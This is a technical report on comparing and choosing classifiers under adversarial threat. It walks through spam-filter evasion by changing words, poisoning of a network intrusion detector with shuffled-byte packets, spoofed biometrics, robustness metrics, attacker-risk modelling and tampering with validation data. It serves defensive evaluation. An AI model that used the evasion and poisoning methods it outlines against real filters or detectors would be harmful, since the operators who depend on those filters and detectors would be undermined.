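1. Sort the words by the size of their weight, ignoring the sign.
2. Starting with the heaviest, misspell the word if it counts towards spam and the message contains it. Insert the word if it counts against spam and the message lacks it.
3. Stop when the permitted number of changes is used up.

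No other set of the same number of changes lowers the total further, so the simulation finds the true worst case for each filter. A weak attack therefore can't have distorted the ranking. Attacks on large neural networks can't guarantee finding the worst case.

Without an attack, all eight filters did about equally well. The score was the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked, counting only the part where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. As the spammer changed more words, the scores fell at very different rates. They reached zero, where all the spam gets through, at 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every number of changes.

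One possible reason is how the classifiers spread weight across words. Suppose a message's total is 6 points above the threshold. If the two heaviest words that the spammer can change have weights of 4 and 3, changing those two is enough to bring the total below the threshold. If every word has a weight of 1, the spammer needs seven changes. The length of the word list can't be the whole explanation, because the support vector machine with 20,000 words did worse than logistic regression with the same number.

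The scores cover a range of thresholds and leave out costs and detection, so they don't measure expected damage. A message with 50 misspelt or irrelevant words, for example, would make many readers suspicious. But the same filter scored best throughout, so the designer didn't have to guess how many words spammers would change.

### A poisoned intrusion detector

The second application did have a point at which the choice changed. It was an intrusion detector that learned what normal network traffic looks like and raised an alarm at anything different. It described each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred. The designer had to choose γ, a setting that controls how far each training packet's influence extends. When γ is high, that influence doesn't extend far, so the detector follows the training data closely.

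Such detectors are retrained regularly on recent traffic, and the attacker exploits this by sending packets that contain the bytes of a planned intrusion in shuffled order. These packets are harmless, but they have the same byte counts as the real intrusion, so the detector learns to treat the intrusion as normal.

Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. But its performance dropped suddenly as poisoned packets entered the training data, and fell below that of γ = 0.01 once they made up about 1% of it. Performance with γ = 0.01 barely changed until poisoned packets exceeded 30% of the training data, and then declined slowly. Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since γ = 0.5 produces a separate peak around each training packet, including the attacker's.

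The training set had 20,000 legitimate packets, so an attacker would need about 200 packets to reach 1% and about 8,600 to reach 30% (this report's own arithmetic). Sending 200 packets is easy for anyone who can reach the network while it collects training data. The test favoured the attacker, though, because the poisoned packets exactly matched the intrusions in the test. It also compared only two values of γ.

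To account for poisoning as well as evasion, an operator can train each candidate on contaminated data and then simulate evasion against it. Detection also has to cover the training stage, when an administrator may notice the strange packets before the detector learns from them.

### A copied face or fingerprint

The third application was a system that checks identity by face and fingerprint. It combines the two similarity scores, taking account of how common each score is among genuine users and impostors. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine attempts, it accepted 0.1% of impostors. Impostors got in 10% of the time with a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of the time with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. An impostor could therefore fool the system by faking only one trait, contrary to what many people believed.

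Biggio and colleagues simulated fakes instead of making them. They replaced the impostor's score for one trait with the genuine user's score, which they concede may be too pessimistic. If only half of the fingerprint copies worked perfectly and the rest were useless, the rate would be about 35%.

The choice between the combined system and a simpler one could depend on which trait attackers can copy. Suppose a system that checks only faces accepts 1% of impostors who bring no fake (an invented figure). The combined system accepts a tenth as many of these impostors. It is also better against impostors with a copied face, whom the face-only system would accept about as often as the real person. But the face-only system accepts only 1% of impostors with a copied fingerprint, while the combined system accepts 70%. If no impostor can copy a face, the face-only system becomes the better choice once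 about 1.3% of impostors can copy a fingerprint.

### Where attack success curves cross

The spam and intrusion results are curves of performance against the attacker's strength. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed similar curves for perturbation size, so that results don't depend on a single size limit. Their robustness curve is the attack success curve with ordinary errors included, so at size zero it starts at the model's error rate. Their margin curve starts at zero and counts inputs whose predicted label an attack can change, whether or not the prediction was correct.

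The follow-up paper, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, uses these curves to show how classifier rankings reverse. In its toy example, one classifier separates two groups of points with a smooth boundary and another with a wavy one. Changes of size ε or 2ε fool the smooth classifier on half the points. Changes of size ε fool the wavy classifier on none of the points, but changes of size 2ε fool it on all of them.

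The same thing happened with small networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test pictures that each network got wrong under attack:

| Limit | Adversarial training | Certified training (Wong and Kolter) | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

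Adversarial training goes from best to worst as the limit rises from 1 level to 8. These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the networks were tested on the full test set of 10,000 pictures. But the figures come from only one attack method, and stronger attacks could change the limits at which one network overtakes another.

They also proved that the curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of limits with no limit in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers where one classifier is better at every limit on the first list and the other is better at every limit on the second. Results at a few limits therefore can't always show which classifier is better at the limits between them.

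Sometimes they can, because an attack success curve never falls. Certified training fails on 73% of pictures at 8 levels, so it fails on at most 73% at any smaller limit. The network in the last column already fails on 74% at 4 levels, so it fails on at least 74% at any larger one. Certified training is therefore better at every limit from 4 to 8, without any further tests. (This inference is the report's own.)

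The operator should test a model against attacks larger than the limit used in its training. On two sets of small greyscale images, networks trained against changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range had curves that bent at about that size. The researchers suspect overfitting, which could happen if training pushes the decision boundary just far enough from each picture to pass the test. An attacker who goes slightly further could then succeed much more often than results within the limit suggest.

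The range of attack limits should end before the changes can turn one class into another. The paper measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes, as a share of the brightness range. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. At half that distance, an attacker can reach the same picture from either original, so no classifier can be right about both. Half the distance is about 34 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 but about 9 on the traffic signs (this report's own calculation), so a range of limits that suits one application may make no sense in another.

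### How far thirty defended networks move

Classifier rankings still change with perturbation size, even with stronger attacks and newer models. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two.

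Changes in rank exaggerate the effect when models are close together. At the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, six of the networks withstood the attack on between 64.2% and 67.3% of pictures, so a gain of just over three percentage points would move the lowest of them past the other five. With 1,000 pictures per network, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. The change in the probability of damage is therefore a better guide for an operator than the change in rank.

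Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of networks, the ImageNet networks I1 and I3, that swapped order under ℓ∞ beyond the usual limit. At 4 levels, I3 withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of pictures and I1 on 45.2%, but I1 did better against larger changes. Most of the movement in the ranking under ℓ∞ must therefore come from smaller changes. The standard ranking is a fairly safe guide if attackers have to make changes at least as large as the usual limit, but it is less safe if small changes, which people miss most often, cause most of the damage.

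### What the Defense Optimality Index hides

To rank models without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index. It compares each model with an imaginary one that resists attacks on every picture as well as the best model in the pool does on that picture. If $\rho_M$ is the robust accuracy of model $M$ and $\rho_*$ that of the imaginary model, the index is

$$\text{DOI}(M)=\frac{\int_0^{T}\rho_M(\tau)\,d\tau}{\int_0^{T}\rho_*(\tau)\,d\tau}$$

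where $T$ is the size at which attacks fool even the imaginary model on every picture.

If the lists for A and B have the same four pictures in the same order, an attacker needs changes of 2, 4, 7 and 8 levels to fool the imaginary model. Its area is 5.25, compared with 4.25 for A and 4.75 for B, so A scores 81% and B scores 90%. B ranks first, although A was safer with the watchful reviewer and against attackers who can change pixels by at most 4 levels.

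Because the index is an area, it shares the area formula's assumption that the chance of missing a change falls in a straight line to zero at $T$. Here $T$ depends on the most robust model's hardest picture, not on any reviewer. If B's last picture needed 80 levels instead of 8, B would score 98% and A 18%, even though A had not changed and a reviewer would almost always catch an 80-level change. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones, and advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

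One advantage of the index over the pool-average score is that adding a third model cannot change the order of the first two if attacks eventually succeed on every picture. The third model can change the imaginary model, and therefore every model's score, but the first two models' areas stay the same and both are divided by the same number.

The ranking also changes little with the number of queries. There is one ranking for each combination of four norms and two datasets, and six of the eight were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. The exceptions were a tie and some small swaps on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ0, for example, C15 was ahead of C8 at 4,000 queries (60.3% to 59.8%) but behind it at 12,000 (56.8% to 63.4%). Extra queries can only make a model look weaker, but C8's score rose because the imaginary model lost even more. To see how much damage extra queries do, an operator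 therefore needs each model's own curve.

### Changing the norm

An attacker who can repaint a few pixels completely has a different capability from one who can shift all of them slightly. The norm represents this difference, and it affects the ranking more than the limit does for many of the networks in Scionis and colleagues' comparison. The table gives the index on CIFAR-10, with the rank among the 20 networks in brackets:

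| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13) | 25.5% (14) | 54.2% (16) | 87.7% (1) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4% (3) | 81.9% (1) | 73.9% (3) | 43.3% (16) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2) | 60.0% (3) | 60.4% (7) | 45.6% (15) |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1% (5) | 64.1% (2) | 82.0% (1) | 54.5% (12) |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2% (1) | 17.3% (18) | 19.9% (18) | 13.5% (18) |

A different network came first under each norm, and each had been trained against that norm. C9 was trained against several norms at once but came only fifteenth under ℓ∞. The rankings agree much more on ImageNet, where I4 came first under three norms and third under ℓ∞. They may agree more partly because all ten ImageNet networks were trained against ℓ∞.

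Göpfert and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary from $x$ is

$$\frac{|b+\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{under }\ell_\infty,\qquad \frac{|b+\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{under }\ell_2,\qquad \frac{|b+\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_\infty}\ \text{under }\ell_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_\infty$ the largest of them. The numerator is the same each time, so a new norm only stretches or compresses the classifier's curve. With curved boundaries, the shape can change too. In one of their examples, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in several.

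Even with linear classifiers, two curves may cross under one norm but not another, because changing the norm rescales each classifier's distances by its own factor. Suppose classifier P uses only one pixel, and Q uses four pixels with equal weights. P's distances are the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but Q's are half as large under ℓ∞. If fooling P on two pictures takes ℓ2 changes of 2 and 5, and fooling Q on them takes 3 and 4, the curves cross. Under ℓ∞, the distances are 2 and 5 for P and 1.5 and 2 for Q, so P is at least as good at every attack size.

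The operator has to test each norm that the attacker might use. Any change within a given ℓ1 or ℓ2 size is also within the same ℓ∞ size, so, as Göpfert and colleagues point out, robustness under ℓ∞ implies robustness under the other two at the same number. But the usual limits differ between norms. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5. To cover it by testing only under ℓ∞, a network would have to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.5, or about 128 brightness levels, and the distances between classes showed that no network could do this.

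### Tuning for attack or for ordinary error

The same question arises when choosing between settings of one method. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compares settings chosen for performance under attack with those chosen for ordinary accuracy. The classifier estimates the probability of a label from nearby training points, and the setting is the bandwidth, which determines how wide an area counts as nearby. A larger bandwidth gives a smoother decision boundary.

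Each run had 400 observations, with a single input $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of label 1 was

$$\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\,(2x-1)\,|2x-1|$$

which rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and is almost flat near the middle. The attacker could move each input by up to a radius of 0 to 0.08, in steps of 0.005. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times at each radius and measured excess error, meaning error beyond what the best possible classifier makes without an attack.

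As the attack radius increased, the bandwidth chosen for the attack increasingly outperformed the one chosen for ordinary accuracy. With the bandwidth chosen for accuracy, the share of inputs close enough to a boundary for an attack to change their label rose sharply. The bandwidth chosen for the attack made only modestly more errors on unattacked inputs at the larger radii.

An example with the same function shows why ordinary validation misses this. The best boundary is at $x$ = 0.5. Suppose a classifier also mislabels a strip from 0.60 to 0.62. The labels there are nearly random, so the strip adds only about 0.05 percentage points of ordinary error. But with a radius of 0.04, an attacker can change the label of every input from 0.56 to 0.66, which exposes a further 10% of all inputs. (This calculation comes from no source.)

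Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $E_0$ is the ordinary excess error, $B_r$ the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change within radius $r$, and $E_r$ the excess error under attack, then

$$\tfrac12\,(E_0+B_r)\;\le\;E_r\;\le\;E_0+B_r$$

Ordinary validation measures only $E_0$. The researchers instead propose fitting all the candidates on one part of the data and picking the one with the fewest errors under attack on the rest. They show that the expected excess error of the selected candidate is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks as the validation set grows. This guarantee requires checking the whole region around each point exactly, which is easy with one input variable but not with a photograph.

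They also show that, for some attack strengths, no method can achieve the best possible rate of improvement for both ordinary error and error under attack. The conflict can be mild. In their one-dimensional example, the error under attack shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ with $n$ training points, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ if the classifier must also achieve the best rate for ordinary error. The second error is larger by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, or about 1.8 with a million training points, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't determine.

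These are worst-case errors within a radius and don't account for costs or a detector, so they don't give the probability of damage. The simulation results also come from one smooth function with one input. They still suggest that an operator who tunes a model should use the assumed attacker during tuning as well as in the final comparison. Otherwise, the best model against that attacker may not be among the final candidates.

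### When the operator has to commit to an attacker

A model is best against every attacker the operator considers possible if it has the lowest probability of damage at every combination of capabilities those attackers could have. For evasion, it is enough for the model to have the lowest attack success rate at every size of change, under each norm and at each level of access. This assumes that larger changes are always easier to notice and that costs and detection are the same for all models. The model's lead over the others also has to exceed the margin of error. If it makes more ordinary errors than they do, the operator still has to check that the attack share is above the break-even point.

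A lead under one norm is not enough to justify choosing a classifier. Scionis and colleagues found C9 less robust than C6 at every size under ℓ∞, but C9's index is more than twice as high as C6's under ℓ1 and nearly twice as high under ℓ0. An operator should reject C9 on this evidence only if attackers can't concentrate their changes on a few pixels.

When no model is best at every attack radius, the operator can still reject any model that another beats at every radius. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with four others on 569 breast-tumour records, at 17 attack radii. Two nearest-neighbour methods made more errors than theirs at every radius, so an operator could reject both without knowing the radius. Two neural-network methods were about as good as theirs at small radii and worse at larger ones, so an operator would reject them only if the attacker was likely to make large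 changes or if they had no other advantage.

For the remaining models, the operator should check whether their probabilities of damage cross within the attacker's plausible range of capabilities. If they don't, the same model is better throughout the range, and the operator can choose it. If they cross but stay close on both sides, either model will do, and the operator can choose by ordinary accuracy or price. The operator has to commit to an assumed attacker only if the probabilities cross within the range and the difference is large.

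The operator should then record the crossing point along with the choice. For the intrusion detector, the administrator would record that γ = 0.5 is slightly better as long as attackers supply less than about 1% of the training packets. If the company starts collecting training data from a network open to outsiders, the administrator can see at once that the detector needs the other setting.

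## Deciding when the attacker is not known

An operator often can't say which of several attackers will turn up. Suppose a photo site expects three kinds. Casual attackers edit pictures by hand or with a free tool, transfer attackers prepare adversarial examples on a substitute model, and full-access attackers have obtained the model's parameters. The table gives the damage each would do, in unnoticed pictures per 100 attempts, and the operator's guess at how common each is. (The models and attackers in this section are invented, and the calculations with them come from no source.)

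| Attacker | Share of attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| Transfer | 15% | 6 | 5 |
| Full access | 5% | 20 | 12 |

Three common decision rules give different answers:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected damage | 2.70 | 4.55 | A |
| Lowest worst-case damage | 20 | 12 | B |
| Lowest maximum regret | 8 | 3 | B |

Regret is the extra damage from deploying a model instead of the best one for the actual attacker. A's regret is largest against full-access attackers (20 − 12 = 8), and B's is largest against casual ones (4 − 1 = 3).

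### What speaks for each rule

A site that faces thousands of attempts a year will suffer total damage close to the average, so minimising expected damage also keeps its actual losses low. The drawback is that this rule needs weights. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the shares of casual, transfer and full-access attempts, A does less damage when

$$3w_1 > w_2 + 8w_3$$

If casual and transfer attempts stay in the ratio 80 to 15, the choice changes from A to B when full-access attempts reach about 23% of the total. The operator guessed 5%, so the true share could be four times as large without changing the choice. If casual attempts make up more than 73% of the total, A is better regardless of how the rest are split between transfer and full-access attempts.

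Minimising the worst case requires no weights for the attackers, and it guarantees that none of those listed can do more than 12 units of damage. It suits an operator who could not survive a single large loss, or whose attackers can all pick whichever method works best. But an attacker who would do almost the same damage with either classifier can decide the choice. Suppose the operator adds an insider who would do 30 units of damage with A and 31 with B. The rule now picks A to avoid 1 unit of damage from the insider, although full-access attackers would still do 8 units less damage with B.

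Minimizing the maximum regret avoids this problem, because B's regret against the insider is only 1 and its maximum stays at 3. However, the choice can then depend on models that nobody would install. Suppose two attackers would do 0 and 10 units of damage with model P, and 6 and 5 with model Q. P has the lower maximum regret (5 against 6). If model R is added, with damages of 20 and 0, its own maximum regret is 20, but it raises P's to 10 and leaves Q's at 6, so Q is chosen instead. No third model could reverse the choice between A and B. A's regret against full-access attackers is always 8 more than B's, and therefore at least 8, while B's regret against the other two attackers can't exceed 5.

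A reasonable compromise is to reject any model whose worst-case damage the organisation could not absorb, then choose the model with the lowest expected damage from the rest. The site would have to install B if it could absorb only 15 units of damage. With a limit of 20, it could install A and watch for signs that full-access attacks are becoming common.

### Where the weights could come from

The weights divide up the attack share π by number of attempts rather than number of attackers, so one person with a script can count for more than a hundred people with photo editors.

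The operator's log of attacks is the obvious source for the weights, but it overstates the share of attacks that are easy to recognise. Suppose the log contains 80 casual attacks, 15 transfer attacks and 5 full-access ones, which match the weights above. If the operator recognises 80%, 50% and 10% of these attacks respectively, the true numbers are about 100, 30 and 50. Full-access attacks then make up 28% of the total, and B has the lower expected damage (6.4 against 7.1). If the log contained three full-access attacks instead of five, A would still be better. The operator can't choose reliably between A and B from such small counts, especially since it usually has to infer the type of attack from the altered picture.

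Security staff can also estimate the weights. Asking them whether full-access attacks could plausibly exceed 23% of attempts is easier than asking for three exact percentages. Public catalogues of incidents help show which attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

All these sources describe attacks on the model now in use, and attackers may behave differently once the operator replaces it.

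### Modelling the attacker's gains and costs

Adversarial risk analysis forecasts attacks from what attackers stand to gain and what they would have to spend. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied it to spam filters. They objected to earlier work based on game theory, which assumed that the attacker and the defender knew each other's gains, costs and beliefs. A defender rarely knows these things about a spammer, so their method represents them by probability distributions:

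1. Use untampered mail to estimate how common spam is, and how often each combination of words occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.
2. List the changes a spammer could make. For each message received, work out which original messages could have led to it.
3. Choose probability distributions for the spammer's gain from a message that gets through, loss from a blocked one, cost of each change, appetite for risk, and belief about what the filter will block.
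4. Draw values from these distributions many times, and each time find the change that would suit the spammer best. The share of draws in which a change comes out best is its forecast probability.
5. Use the forecast to classify the message received.

In step 4, a spammer who thinks the filter will block change $a$ with probability $q_a$ compares the changes by their expected utility:

$$q_a\,u_{\text{blocked}}(a)+(1-q_a)\,u_{\text{through}}(a)$$

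In step 5, the filter blocks message $x'$ if

$$c_{\text{miss}}\,P(\text{spam})\sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;c_{\text{false}}\,P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$$

The sum runs over every original $x$ that could have become $x'$, including $x'$ itself, and $P(x\to x')$ is the forecast from step 4. The two costs are for missing spam and for blocking legitimate mail. The rule assumes that only spammers alter messages and that the training data are clean.

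The hardest quantity to specify is $q_a$, because the spammer's belief about the filter depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks about the spammer, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring $q_a$ on the defender's estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam, with some uncertainty around it.

Their method builds a new classifier instead of choosing between finished ones, but an operator can use the same kind of forecast to weight each model. Suppose every attacker has 1,000 pictures and values each one that gets through unnoticed at between €0 and €50, with all amounts equally likely. Casual edits are free, a substitute model costs €500 and full access costs €5,000.

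With A installed, casual edits would get 10 pictures through, a substitute 60 and full access 200. The 20% of attackers who value a picture at less than €10 make casual edits, the 44% who value it at between €10 and about €32 build a substitute, and the other 36% pay for full access. Expected damage is 10.0 per 100 attempts. With B installed, the methods would get 40, 50 and 120 pictures through. Compared with casual edits, the ten extra pictures from a substitute aren't worth €500 to anyone, and the 80 extra from full access aren't worth €5,000, so everybody makes casual edits and expected damage is 4.0. B is therefore much better, although A was better when the weights were the same for both models. The result depends on the invented prices, but an operator who uses fixed weights ignores how the choice of model changes the methods attackers use.

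### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter on a public set of 4,601 e-mails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. They trained on three-quarters of the mail and tested on the rest, repeating this for 100 different splits. The simulated spammer could insert one word into each message and knew how likely the filter was to block the result. They compared the filter with a naive Bayes classifier that accounted for costs but not for attackers. They then let the spammer insert two words and added two other collections of mail.

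| Mail collection | Words inserted, at most | Accuracy, risk analysis | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Spam missed, risk analysis | Spam missed, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 91.9% | 76.1% | 17.7% | 50.0% |
| Spambase | 2 | 90.4% | 72.4% | 18.7% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 82.4% | 53.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 95.8% | 80.0% | 5.7% | 100% |

On Ling-Spam, naive Bayes was right about 80% of messages while letting through all the spam, because most of the mail was legitimate. In the one-word test, the new filter also blocked less legitimate mail, 1.9% against about 6.8%. (The paper prints 68% for naive Bayes, which is impossible given its accuracy.)

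The new filter even did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on untouched mail, partly because the simulated spammer almost always inserted a word, which carried only a small penalty. A message that looked like unaltered spam was therefore probably legitimate, and the filter learned to pass it. Many real spammers don't bother to adapt, so the filter could let their ordinary spam through.

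The test was also favourable because the spammer's gains and costs equalled the averages the defender had assumed. Accuracy stayed above 87% when the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed from the defender's assumptions. A game-theoretic filter, which treated those assumptions as certain, did about as well when they were nearly right but worse when they were far off. When the defender allowed for much more uncertainty than there was, the game-theoretic filter did better. These tests didn't cover wrong assumptions about gains and costs, which an operator would also have to guess.

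Without limits on the attack, the number of possible originals doubles with every word on the list. Sampling half of them roughly halved the typical running time and reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The method also needs a classifier that estimates how often each message occurs in each class, which most image classifiers don't do. Naveiro and colleagues left neural networks, poisoned training data, several simultaneous attackers and learning from repeated attacks for later work.

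### Scoring attacks with FRAME

An operator without the data for such a model might start from a questionnaire. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe an automated procedure that ranks the attacks on a machine-learning system by risk. The system's owner first picks one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers questions about the system, what that attacker can do and how serious the consequences would be. The procedure then computes a score from 0 to 10 for each attack on its list:

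- Feasibility is the product of the answers, each between 0 and 1, about the conditions that the attack needs. FRAME takes the logarithm and rescales it so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
- The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems, with more weight on closer matches.
- Likelihood is feasibility times success rate. FRAME computes it separately for digital attacks and physical ones (such as a sticker on a road sign), then combines the two into the probability that at least one works.
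- The score is likelihood times impact times ten.

For example, an attack might have a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.8 in digital form, and a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.5 in physical form. The likelihoods are then 0.48 and 0.10, which combine to 1 − 0.52 × 0.90 = 0.53. With an impact of 0.9, the score is 4.8. The printed formula for impact gives lower values for more severe consequences, which contradicts the accompanying text. Subtracting the formula's result from one would match the text.

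Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including an e-mail malware filter and a program that ranks customer reviews for an online shop. When the attacker poses as a buyer, the top risk to the review program was submitting variants of a review and watching how they ranked (a score of 5.98), followed by preparing reviews on a substitute model (5.59). Attacks that slow the system down or copy the model scored below 3. The program's owners strongly agreed with this order. Three specialists rated the accuracy of FRAME's risk rankings at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems.

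These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the specialists saw FRAME's output before judging it. Asking them for their own rankings first, or running the attacks, would have been a better test. The success rates that ChatGPT-4o extracted from published papers also contain errors. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

FRAME can help an operator decide which attackers to simulate, but its scores can't rank models. Two candidates with the same architecture and purpose get the same success rates from the literature, even if one has far better protection. The rescaling also hides differences between systems. If three attacks have feasibilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 on one system and 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on another, both sets are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0, although every attack is nine times as feasible on the first system.

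To account for adversarial training, FRAME's extension for defended models multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after training, even though the old score already includes the success rate before training. If training cut the success rate from 80% to 30%, the score should fall to 38% of its old value, but FRAME would reduce it to 30%. Feasibility scores also don't give the weights for expected damage, since an attack can be easy without anyone having a reason to carry it out.

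### Tampering with the selection

Attackers who can't fool the best model may be able to get the operator to install a worse one. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, presented in April 2026, showed that an attacker can do this without touching the training data or the models, by tampering with the validation data, the labelled examples on which an operator compares candidate models. They replaced the validation data and compared the model that came out best with the one that should have. The table gives the ratio of the two models' results for an attacker with access to all the candidates. A ratio above 1 means the attack did harm.

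| Task | Loss on genuine data | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 21.27 | 3.82 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Spoken commands | 4.14 | 0.80 |

The attack on processing time backfired on two of the three tasks, leaving the operator with a faster model. An attacker who knew only the range of architectures did about as well overall. Replacing only part of the validation data often worked too, though results for spoken commands were erratic. *Moshi Moshi?* (2025), an earlier account of the attack, reports an average success rate of 75%, which does not show this variation between tasks.

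Pajola and colleagues tested selection by validation loss on one fixed dataset, not selection by expected damage. Someone could tamper with more of the inputs to an estimate of expected damage, including the detector's verdicts and the cost matrix. In the extreme case, a tampered picture would count fully against the better model and not at all against the worse one. If the better model leads by 0.10 on 200 pictures, replacing 19 of them would be enough to reverse their ranking.

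The researchers didn't test any defences, but ordinary controls address the problem directly:

- The operator should collect the test pictures, not a vendor whose model is in the comparison.
- Few people should be able to change the pictures, verdicts or costs, and the operator should record a digital fingerprint of each file before the comparison starts.
- The operator should repeat the comparison without each source of pictures in turn, and investigate if a single source decides the result.
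- Someone else should check the chosen model on fresh pictures from a separate source. This also corrects for the luck that makes a winning model look too safe.

### What the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour or outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, quotes this provision. It doesn't prescribe a way of measuring success or require anyone to choose models by expected damage, but an estimate of expected damage could be part of the statement of remaining risk that Cox and Bunzel think the Act calls for.

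The provision can hardly mean that nobody may ever fool the system, because even a perfect classifier can be easy to fool. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the correct class depends on which side of the equator a point is on. With 10,000 dimensions, as in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, at least 99% of the points are within 0.1 of the plane between the classes, so a small change can move almost any point across it. Real photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the example doesn't show how vulnerable a particular filter is.

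The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under EU product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator who plans to swap one classifier for another should therefore get legal advice on whether the swap counts as a significant change. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to some products, now including machinery, but the laws for their sectors are to adopt corresponding requirements. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements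 of the EU's separate regulation on digital products also counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in series-production road vehicles and the danger that faulty outputs, systematic errors or random hardware failures make a vehicle behave unsafely. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The contents list of the August 2024 draft includes metrics, thresholds and the selection of AI technologies, so a comparison of models could serve as evidence. But the published scope mentions neither attackers nor expected damage. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so it may change.

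A regulator or safety assessor would ask for more than a comparison of models. Even if model A leads to less damage than model B, the operator still has to argue that A's damage is acceptable.

### What a reviewer should find in the file

A reviewer who was not involved in the choice should be able to reproduce it from the file, then change an assumption and see whether the choice changes.

| Entry | What it should record |
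|---|---|
| Attacker assumptions | Each attacker's purpose, access and limits, the source of the weights, and the decision rule |
| Attack strength for each model | The attacks and the number of queries, with results from a different kind of attack in case a model only hides its weaknesses from the usual ones |
| Detection data | Who judged the altered inputs, how many they judged and missed, which model each input was meant to fool, and how many untouched inputs they flagged |
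| Costs | The cost matrix, who set it, and how far the figures can move before the choice changes |
| Intervals | The margin of error for each model and for the differences between models, including the uncertainty in the detection data |
| Switching points | The conditions under which another model becomes the better choice |
| Control of the data | Who supplied the inputs, verdicts and costs, and who could have changed them |
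| Next test | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

Those events should include a newly published attack, a leak of the model's parameters, retraining, and a change of moderators. The operator can derive others from the switching points. If the log contains 80 casual and 15 transfer attacks, and the recognition rates are those assumed earlier, model A is better with three full-access attacks and model B is better with four. An operator who installs A should therefore repeat the test as soon as the fourth appears.
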